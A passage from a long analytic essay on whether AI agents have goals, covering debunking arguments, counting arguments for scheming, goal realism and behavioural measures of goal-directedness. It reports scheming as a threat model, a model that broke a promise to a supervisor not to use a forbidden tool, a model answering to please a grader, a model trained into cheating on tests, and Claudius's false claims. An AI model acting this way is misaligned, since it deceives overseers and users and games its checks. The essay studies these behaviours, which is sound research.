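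Supporters of the first view often say that a language model is "just" predicting the next word or multiplying matrices, a habit that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls "justaism". They reason that the mathematics fully accounts for the model's outputs, so there is nothing left for goals to explain.

Shevlin objects that the same reasoning would eliminate human minds. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. For the human sense of temperature, the first level is its purpose, such as detecting when the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The second is the procedure, which compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells. The third is the physical machinery, including the nerves from the skin to the brain. All three descriptions can be true at once. A complete account of a language model's matrices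 does not show that the model has no goals, any more than a complete account of the neurons that moved the woman's arm would show that she had none.

Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy", which is to conclude that because developers train a language model to predict words, predicting words is all it does. People who reason this way overlook the later training that shapes models for other purposes. They also confuse the task used to train a system with the abilities it learned from that training.

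These replies show only that a mechanism can have goals, not that any particular one does. The debunkers are right, for example, that Braitenberg's vehicle has none.

Shevlin also accepts the debunking argument's point that some mental concepts depend on how a system works and not only on what it can do. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet many can accurately judge whether two drawings show the same object rotated. They do the task without imagery, and nobody concludes from their success that they must have an unusual kind of it. Shevlin calls concepts like imagery, nausea and pain "deep", and concepts like belief and desire "shallow" because they depend less on the mechanism.

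The concept of a goal seems shallow in his sense, but not so shallow that a system has a goal whenever it behaves as if it did. Devaluation tests show that having a goal depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, though perhaps not on what it is made of.

Another debunking argument is that chatbots learn from human text, which is full of remarks about wants and feelings, so they would make such remarks about themselves whether or not they had wants or feelings. Shevlin takes this argument more seriously, because people, unlike chatbots, acquire these concepts by dealing with the world and with one another. He also mentions Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude that ran a small vending business in the company's offices. It claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". A chatbot's statement that it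 wants something is therefore weak evidence that it does. Even people's reports don't always match their choices, as Reber's patients showed.

The roleplay view explains such statements well, but Shevlin thinks it is incomplete. An actor playing an angry man only pretends to be angry, but he really intends to portray anger, and this intention explains his performance. If a language model has no mental states, something else must explain why its character behaves so consistently. Shevlin considers whether the model merely combines fragments of human writing, as in the Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture after seeing only part of it. He finds this plausible for early models, but less so for assistants that search the web, take in new information and cooperate with other agents. His objection to the roleplay view is strongest for systems that act in the world, because a coding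 agent playing a programmer still has to produce a program that runs.

Philosophers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the way language models use words. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that models can coin names for new things, such as parts of a picture they have drawn with typed characters, and that this seems to require an intention to refer to those things. They suggest that models have such intentions if attributing them best explains the behaviour. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from the premise that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions and conclude that their words have no literal meaning. Both sides accept that certain uses of language require intentions, so fluent text alone is not enough to determine whether a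 model has them.

### Can unstable behaviour express a goal?

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Murray Shanahan and others observed in 2023 that a small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. A person who wants a drink will usually still want it if the question is reworded. If a model's apparent aim changes with the phrasing, it is hard to say that its actions all serve one goal. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) makes such stability a condition of agency. On its account, a system is an agent to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour, in many environments, to achieve coherent goals.

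Some of the evidence could indicate either strategy or instability in a model's behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer after it had played the other role. It might have learned that low offers risk rejection, which would be a strategy, or the earlier conversation might have shifted its answers, which would be instability. The later GPT-4 version made the same offer whether or not it had played the other role first.

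Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the objection. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent. An agent playing chess has the goal of winning and no goals concerning a poem that the same model wrote yesterday. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers. The first reply is more promising, because the second could explain almost anything a chatbot writes unless someone specifies in advance which answers would not please the user.

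They also raise three doubts about newer agents that write software. Users set these agents' goals, and each session starts without any memory of the last. Their behaviour also has several sources, including training and the user's instructions, so their apparent goals may be a "patchwork" of competing tendencies. Hommel uses the same word for human goals, so if he is right, this doubt applies to people too. The lack of memory is a good reason to deny that such an agent has a long-term ambition, but not to deny that it has a goal that lasts one session.

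The instability objection arose when most people used language models to answer short questions. Agents now do much longer tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a researcher at the testing organisation METR. METR has since reported that the capabilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

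A horizon of almost five hours refers to how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model works. It means that the model can complete projects with many steps that depend on one another. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a coding agent divides its objective into smaller ones, writes and tests code in several files, and tries something else when a plan fails. Every error message and every file it opens is new text that could change its behaviour.

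A rough calculation shows how much stability this takes. Suppose a project has 200 steps and losing track of the aim at any one of them would ruin it. To succeed half the time, the agent would have to stay on track at each step with a probability of at least 0.5^(1/200), or about 0.9965, which means losing track no more than about once in 290 steps on average. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so they may lose track more often than this, but returning to the task after a mistake is itself behaviour organised towards an outcome. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that language models are too unstable to pursue any goal within a session.

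Time horizons are much weaker evidence of stability between sessions than within one, because they do not measure whether an agent that finishes a project under one set of instructions would abandon it under slightly different ones. Finishing a project also does not reveal exactly which outcome the agent was pursuing. The outcome might be a program that works, the user's approval, or a program that passes the tests, and all three can require the same actions unless, for example, the tests contain a mistake. Part of what keeps the agent on task may also be outside the model, in the written instructions, the list of steps and the test results. People rely on shopping lists in the same way, so this does not show that the agent has no goal, but it makes it harder to say that the goal is in the network.

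Persistence also does not require a goal, since overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. AI agents change their methods when a plan fails, which is better evidence of a goal because a fixed routine would not do that. But long tasks do not test whether an agent would stop if the outcome lost its value.

An experimenter could try this by telling an agent halfway through that nobody needs the program any more. But if the agent stopped, it might only be treating the message as an instruction to stop. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar problem with tests of what models believe. Models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so it is hard to tell whether new information has changed a model's beliefs or only given it a new role. Leaving the news in a file for the agent to find would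 make it look less like an order, though the agent might still treat it as part of a role-play.

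## The dispute over whether an AI's goals cause its behaviour

People who make forecasts about more capable AI systems worry about scheming, in which a system behaves well in training only because this will help it pursue a different goal later. Its behaviour in training may not reveal that goal, since an honest system would behave the same way. Forecasts about scheming therefore depend on what a goal is. If a goal is a part of the system that causes its behaviour, almost any goal could produce the same good behaviour. But if "goal" is only a label for certain patterns of behaviour, it is harder to say what the hidden goal would be.

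### Counting possible goals

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument that training is likely to produce schemers. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, such as being helpful to users. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, people should expect training to produce a schemer.

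*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to ordinary learning and gets an absurd result. If a neural network is learning to add two numbers of up to four digits, there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. In one experiment, the network trained on only 992 problems. A rule picked at random from all those that fit the 992 would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. By this reasoning, the network should memorise its examples and fail at almost all the others, but real networks learn rules that also work on new problems.

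The computer scientist Tom Goldstein and his colleagues showed that the bad solutions exist by deliberately producing networks that sorted their training examples almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5 per cent on new examples, although bad networks lay close to it. Training clearly does not pick at random from all the networks that fit the examples.

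Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should consider them all equally likely. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. If "random" means choosing the two ends at random, the probability is 1/3. If it means choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at right angles, the probability is 1/2. If it means choosing the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. The share of possible AI minds with friendly goals similarly depends on how one groups minds by their goals.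 The post still accepts that counting provides some evidence, though less the further it is from how developers train these systems.

Carlsmith replied that people sensibly reason this way when they know very little. If a man ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it is a good guess that he ate at a Chinese one. It remains a good guess even if the same reasoning would have failed when he once went golfing in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. But restaurants are separate things that anyone can count, and part of the dispute is whether goals are too.

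Other critics defended a more careful version of the argument, which counts the possible settings of a network's connections instead of the rules it could learn. Simple rules correspond to more settings than complicated ones do, so this method correctly predicts that networks learn to add. The parody therefore defeats only the version that counts rules. Using the careful version requires knowing which goals are simple for a network to acquire, and nobody has worked this out.

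### The goal slot

Even someone who distrusts the principle of indifference might accept it for goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying it only to the things that explain the rest. If goals explain behaviour, one could count possible goals without counting possible behaviours, and the parody about addition would no longer apply.

This reasoning fits a picture of AI that Carlsmith describes, although he considers it an open question whether real systems match it. In this picture, an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine containing its knowledge and planning ability. Putting a new goal in the slot would immediately set the whole engine to work on it. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals come before behaviour in the order of explanation goal realism. They defend goal reductionism instead, the view that an AI learns many responses that particular situations trigger,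 which people may or may not choose to sum up as a goal.

They also give a practical reason to doubt that training would produce a goal slot. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained parts. Beren Millidge, whom they quote, explains that a system ready for any goal must keep information that its current goal does not require, and cannot take shortcuts that work only for that goal. For example, a chess program that might be told to lose could not ignore moves just because they were bad for winning.

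This is a good argument about a program with one job, but training a system as a whole can still produce separate parts. One commenter pointed out that evolution shaped whole organisms, and they turned out very modular. The fly's movable goal signal is an example. The benefits of flexibility may also outweigh its drawbacks. Carlsmith observes that people can often do an unfamiliar task reasonably well on the first attempt, and he expects AI systems that match them across varied tasks to need a similarly reusable ability to plan.

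Language agents already have something like a goal slot, which is the user's instruction. The same network will fix a program for one user and plan a holiday for another because each typed a different request. But the counting argument depends on a hidden goal, and the presence of a visible instruction does not show that training has also put a hidden goal somewhere in the network.

### An inner objective that misdescribes the behaviour

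Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit inner objective need not be the system's goal. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the program chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. An engineer who examined the program might conclude that its goal was to avoid lawsuits, but its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose. If the model proposed an enormous number, the program would choose one that fooled the classifier, such as a plan for the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate.

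The program's choice depends heavily on how many proposals it searches. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in 10,000 is a plan for endless cleaning, and that such plans always get the lowest estimate. With ten proposals, the chance that at least one is such a plan is about 0.1 per cent, so the program nearly always chooses a real operation. With 100,000 proposals and the same classifier, the chance is over 99.99 per cent, so the program will almost certainly choose endless cleaning.

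The example shows that finding an objective inside a program is not enough to predict what the program will do, but the objective still matters. If the engineer replaced the classifier with one that estimated cost, the program would choose different plans, so the classifier is one of the causes of its behaviour. When the search is large, "get a low score from the classifier" describes that behaviour very well, but the engineer mistakenly labelled the objective "avoid lawsuits".

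Belrose and Pope add that more searching would not lead the planner to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The classifier learned from ordinary medical plans, so replacing a mention of blackmail with another mention of cleaning or checking would lower the estimate further. This is plausible for a classifier that recognises features of a text, but less reassuring about a system that predicts the effects of its plans, since blackmail might really prevent lawsuits.

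### What the frog is aiming at

Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Where frogs live, small dark dots are usually flies, so a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies as a frog that aims at flies, and natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor insisted that there must be a fact about which one a frog is aiming at, and he attacked the theory of natural selection because it could not determine which.

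Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher of biology, answered that the theory is fine and that Fodor should give up the idea that the frog's aim is so precise. Belrose and Pope extend this answer to AI. They think that people who fear that training will give a system a stand-in for the intended goal are repeating Fodor's mistake. In their view, training only has to produce a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to encounter.

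In an experiment that one reader raised in the discussion of the essay, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand edge of the level. The program learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. While the coin stayed at the edge, nobody could tell from the program's success which aim it had, just as nobody can tell from a frog's catch whether it is after flies or dots. Moving the coin revealed the difference. Placing the coin at random in about two per cent of the training rounds was enough to make the program go for the coin. This supports Belrose and Pope's view that the training examples determine the goal, but it also shows that good behaviour in training can conceal a difference that matters later.

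Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a similar problem about a mouse that heads for some cheese. It might want that piece or any piece, or it might just want to stop being hungry. They suggest that researchers question the assumption that inner goals cause behaviour. But a state can cause behaviour without having a precise content. Some state makes the frog's tongue shoot out at a small dark dot, even if no fact settles whether that state stands for "fly" or "dot". The precise content may not matter to a forecast either. One commenter remarked that an immensely powerful frog that filled space with flies that were also black dots would be equally alarming whether its goal was described as flies or as dots.

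### Predicting goals from training data

Belrose and Pope propose predicting an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data. They argue that virtually all AI systems learn to imitate some body of examples. If the examples show people trying to win at chess, a system that imitates them well will also behave as if it were trying to win. They include reinforcement learning in this claim because, in their view, a program trained this way imitates those of its own attempts that earned more reward than expected and learns to act unlike those that earned less.

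Researchers can examine training data, whereas they cannot directly observe an unknown inner goal. But training data can contain many conflicting goals, and Belrose and Pope acknowledge that they do not know which will dominate in unfamiliar situations or how they will affect agents over long periods. Forecasts about scheming mainly concern such cases.

One commenter on the essay compared its proposal to behaviourism and predicted that it would fail for the same reasons. A co-author replied that behaviourism suits AI better than it suits people, because the training equations directly make some actions more likely and others less likely. That is true, but the equations do not specify what mechanism will produce the actions after training. For example, reward made all of Adams's rats press the lever, and a devaluation test was needed to show which were pressing for the food.

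### Real without being fundamental

Goal reductionists say that an AI has no true underlying goal, only a collection of learned responses. One critic answered by comparing goals to a nuclear explosion, which is only a large number of splitting atoms and fast neutrons. Explosions are still real, even though no exact number of atoms has to split before something counts as one, and knowing that one is about to happen lets people predict a great deal.

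The same critic imagined a chess-playing AI that nobody has ever seen turn a pawn into a knight. Players rarely do this, because a queen is nearly always more useful. A list of the AI's past responses gives no reason to expect the move, but someone who thinks the AI is trying to win will expect it when only a knight would win. So the goal is more than shorthand for behaviour that people have already seen.

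Belrose and Pope can accept much of this, since they allow that a goal may compactly explain what an AI does. But they hold that behaviour is more basic, because a system's goal cannot change without changing what the system would do in some possible situation, and this kind of dependence usually indicates which of two things is more basic. A thermostat is a counterexample. Turning its dial from 20 to 22 degrees changes what it would do in a room at 21 degrees, but the dial's position explains the heating, not the other way round. The fly's goal signal supports the realist better than a thermostat does, because the fly changed course when experimenters moved the signal.

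Carlsmith thinks explicit goals ordinarily help explain what people do. For example, someone buys a flight to New York because she wants to go there and understands that the flight will get her there. Another commenter thought goal reductionism was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, but found most of the essay's arguments too confused to settle either question. Devaluation experiments support the claim about humans. The claim about language models needs new evidence because agents built from them, which the commenter noted did not work very well at the time, can now finish projects that would take a skilled person hours.

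The choice between the two views may be too stark. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his report, Carlsmith contrasts a system whose goal is separate from its abilities with one whose apparent goal emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires. He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. They can plan for an unfamiliar task, but they also grab a cookie because they happen to walk past the jar. A bond trader may do better by following rules of thumb than by reasoning about each trade, although the same rules would not work in cryptocurrency markets.

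### The appeal to Dennett and the Churchlands

Belrose and Pope name Dennett, Paul and Patricia Churchland and Rosenberg as philosophers who hold some form of goal reductionism. Dennett's position is milder than theirs. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he holds that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. For example, describing a grid of 900 black and white dots one by one takes 900 bits. "Ten black, then ten white, and so on" is much shorter, even with a list of exceptions. He thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind, so whether a system has them does not depend on whether anyone chooses to interpret it that way.

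Dennett also thinks that beliefs have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window should draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and he thinks this is because the sign more reliably makes people in New York believe that lunch is free. But he doubts that each belief is a separate structure in the brain, as Fodor supposed. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) describes a conflict between Dennett's view and the view that beliefs are internal states that cause actions. Dennett also thinks that two interpretations of a person could be equally good overall and still disagree even about whether she will kill herself, and that no deeper fact would show which was right. The reductionists can fairly cite him on that point, but not for the claim that goals explain nothing.

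Paul Churchland is an eliminativist, so he would drop the word "goal", which reductionists want to keep as a useful summary. Belrose and Pope write in a note that the Churchlands deny that mental states can truly be about anything, but this claim is hard to reconcile with his later work. According to a review of his book *Plato's Camera*, he thinks that groups of neurons form maps of the world, such as a map of how faces differ. He does reject the idea that the brain's basic representations resemble sentences. Rosenberg is closer to the reductionists on the frog, but he goes further than they need to, because he denies that nature has any real purposes.

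### Goals as models of a wanted world

A goal could be inside a system and guide it without being stored in a separate part of it. Ngo (2026) suggests in *On Goal-Models* that a goal resembles a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Economists usually represent what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep".

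His example is an architect who wants to build a great cathedral. She has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but might be unable to score every other building by its distance from her ideal. She can still keep making changes that bring the cathedral closer to that ideal. Similarly, a rocket fixed on a target corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

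Small corrections work best when the agent is already fairly close to the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company first has to choose between possible careers, and she cannot make that choice through small corrections. Ngo suggests that people choose between such plans partly by asking which fits their idea of who they are, and that keeping this idea intact is therefore a kind of steering.

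The proposal fits the fly, which compares the direction it is facing with the direction it wants. It may also fit the architect, whose goal depends on so much knowledge of buildings that nobody could transfer it to a mind that lacked that knowledge. But Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and says he does not know what a world-model is. He suspects that it consists of many smaller models that sometimes conflict, and he has no settled account of how they produce a decision. Without such an account, nobody can use the proposal to predict what an agent with conflicting aims will do.

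A commenter on the post gave a working example of a goal without a utility function. A decision transformer is a program that learns to predict what happens in records such as those of video games. If a user specifies that the player will eventually win, the program predicts the actions such a player would take and carries them out. It often plays fairly well, but it does not reliably choose the action most likely to win. The specified outcome therefore helps cause the program's behaviour but does not fully describe it.

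### What follows if goals are real but not separable

The counting argument assumes that training could give equally capable systems any of a vast number of goals, so it is much weaker if an AI's goals are mixed up with its knowledge and habits. Carlsmith gives a human example of why the assumption may be wrong. Bob cares deeply about animals and takes a job on a factory farm so that he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred is indifferent to animals and loves the work. Bob would probably do the job worse, because his compassion would distract him and make him gentler with the animals. A schemer that disliked its tasks might likewise do worse in training than a system with no other aim, and training would then tend to change the schemer. Carlsmith points out that spies and people who work only for money can perform very well, so the example gives some reason to doubt the assumption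 but doesn't prove that schemers would fail.

Scheming may also require cleaner goals than most tasks do. A model can learn to be helpful largely through good habits. To scheme, it would have to make those habits depend on a calculation about its future power and be ready to abandon them when that calculation favoured doing so.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that other arguments for scheming do not rely on counting in the same way. In one, a system acquires an ambitious goal as a by-product of training, then learns enough about its situation to realise that behaving well will protect the goal. The goal must last and guide planning, but it does not need its own slot. In another, training pushes a system towards whichever high-scoring goal is nearest to the one it has, which might be a schemer's goal. This argument is weaker if goals are messy, because changing the goal might mean changing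 many habits rather than one small part.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Defeating one argument for scheming cannot justify a number that low. They also offer some evidence about what training favours, such as networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly. This counts against scheming because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on seeing a subtle sign that it could escape. But language models already respond very differently to small changes in wording, so this tendency cannot rule scheming out.

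Messy goals are not necessarily safe, since people have them and still seek power. They could also be harder to correct. An engineer could replace a bad goal that was stored in one place, but if it was spread through a system's habits and knowledge, the engineer might have to retrain much of the system and still not be sure that the goal was gone.

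## Measuring goals from AI behaviour

An engineer who has retrained an AI system to remove a goal can check the result by watching what the system does, but any behaviour fits many goals. A chatbot that gives a correct answer may be trying to help the user, to win the user's approval or to score well with the program marking it. An observer can even find a goal that fits perfectly and explains nothing, such as the goal of doing exactly what the system did. There is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

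Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of techniques for finding the goal that best explains a record of choices. Even that goal may explain the choices poorly, so researchers also try to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which behaviour is organised towards an outcome.

### How much a goal helps to predict a choice

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. By this measure, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices better than chance by assuming it pursues that outcome.

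Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to the left or to the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves one way. A utility function gives +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. One forecaster knows nothing about the mouse and gives each move a probability of 1/2. A second forecaster supposes that the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes, and predicts

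P(move) = exp(β × U(move)) / [exp(β × U(towards)) + exp(β × U(away))]

where U is the utility of a move and β is how reliably the mouse picks the better one. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer and fewer mistakes. This formula assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond how well it does on average. The researchers choose the β that makes the second forecaster as accurate as possible. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this forecaster gave to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for the forecaster who knew nothing.

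If the mouse goes towards the cheese nine times in ten, the best β is about 1.10, and the second forecaster predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.9. This forecaster's average is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.325, while the other's is ln 0.5, or −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards the cheese eight times in ten, which scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

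Scores add up over successive choices, so the scores for ten choices by the first mouse total 3.7 nats. A record of nine moves towards the cheese and one away is therefore about 40 times more probable for this mouse than for one that moves at random. A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.37 per choice, because its moves are just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark such cases.

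When nobody knows the goal in advance, an algorithm can search for the utility function that gives the highest score, but that function may not be the true one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with a target in one corner and a cliff along one edge. They enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges and calculated the best moves for each version. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score from the search stayed high, because the algorithm found a narrower goal, reaching only the nearest target squares, which predicted the moves better.

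Using this measure, we can also mistake a means for an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence an outcome only through some earlier state, it will score at least as high for that state as for the outcome. For example, if a woman could affect whether she buys a house only through her savings, she would score at least as high for having savings as for having a house.

A program's score for a goal depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. A program that always responds to a situation in the same way can get the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. The program that learned to go right in a video game would score equally well for going right and for collecting the coin, as long as the coin stayed at the right-hand edge. Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle,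 which always turns the correct way, would get a perfect score for approaching the lamp, so a high score alone would not convince a representationalist that a system has a goal.

### Whether a model does as well as it can

A poor chess player who is trying hard to win may lose to a strong one who is bored, so success is an unreliable guide to how hard someone is trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a goal it has been given, and calculate it as

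GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1 even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

The models stacked simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but the readings were typically off by about 10 per cent. Two blocks picked at random add up to 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. Its score is its actual gain over random choice, 1.5 centimetres, divided by the 2 centimetres it could have gained, or 0.75.

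Everitt and colleagues measured what a model was capable of by testing each necessary skill separately. For the tower task, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

| Task | What the model had to do | Skills tested separately | Result |
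|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights | No model clearly reached 1 |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements | Several models reached 1 |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers, despite distractions and actions that sometimes went wrong | The same, plus building | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high |
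| Combined | Measure, plan and build | All of the above | No model clearly reached 1 |

The eight models were Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest to full goal-directedness overall, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were excellent at building when that was their only job but no better than the others at the larger task that included it. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, and developers have since replaced all eight models. We can therefore infer little from the ranking about the agents people use now, particularly as the study left out the reasoning models of the time, which kept inventing the environment's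 replies.

The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them. Averaging four readings would have halved the typical error. This is a little like goal neglect in people.

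The length of the conversation does not seem to explain the result. Long conversations can make models perform worse, but the Gemini models usually did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they were given the undivided task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do. The models may have fallen short because they were also pursuing something else. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that has learned to do so will take fewer readings. The score measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so it cannot show whether the model has another goal.

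### Separating the grader from the user

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores a model's answers. A model trained this way might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI that tells them apart by changing what a model believes about the grader.

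The simplest way to do this would be to mention the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example. A user asked a version of OpenAI's model o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. Such prompts are unreliable, though, because a capable model may not believe them or may realise that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 treated one such conflict between grader and user preferences as a test and wrote its code the way the users preferred.

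The researchers therefore put the beliefs into the model by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and transcripts of company meetings. One copy of the model read that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. A second copy read the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never what AI models did, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is the gap

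R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

where R is how often the model's code has feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The second party is essential. When the researchers had tried changing beliefs about one party at a time, models assumed that the others agreed with it. One that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it.

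Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They created conflicts between the grader and either users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law over three coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while results changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

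The starkest result concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. When the late version had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that the leadership wants honesty, it broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, about as often as before it read any documents. When it had read the reverse, it did so 9 per cent of the time. The early version's figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

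Outcome devaluation also separates two explanations that normally predict the same action, but it does so by changing what the rat wants. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader and, if the method worked as intended, left what it wanted unchanged. Their experiment is therefore closer to a test of Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion than of the desire criterion. To devalue the outcome, researchers would have to convince the model that the grader's score no longer affects anything and see whether it stops trying to please the grader. That might also show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, which the present method cannot distinguish.

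The researchers checked the method on three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because its training had worked least well. A stronger check used a copy of the same model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose training had led it to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

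The main evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Training a model on invented documents also changes it slightly, and the researchers did not check broadly for side effects. Even so, this is better evidence of a goal than a high score on a task, because it shows that the model's choices follow one party's wishes when the two parties' wishes conflict.

### The missing cheese and the second mouse

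Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They describe a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Nothing it does gets it closer to cheese, so its search looks the same as aimless wandering. MacDermott's measure gives every mouse in this grid a score of zero, whether or not it wants cheese.

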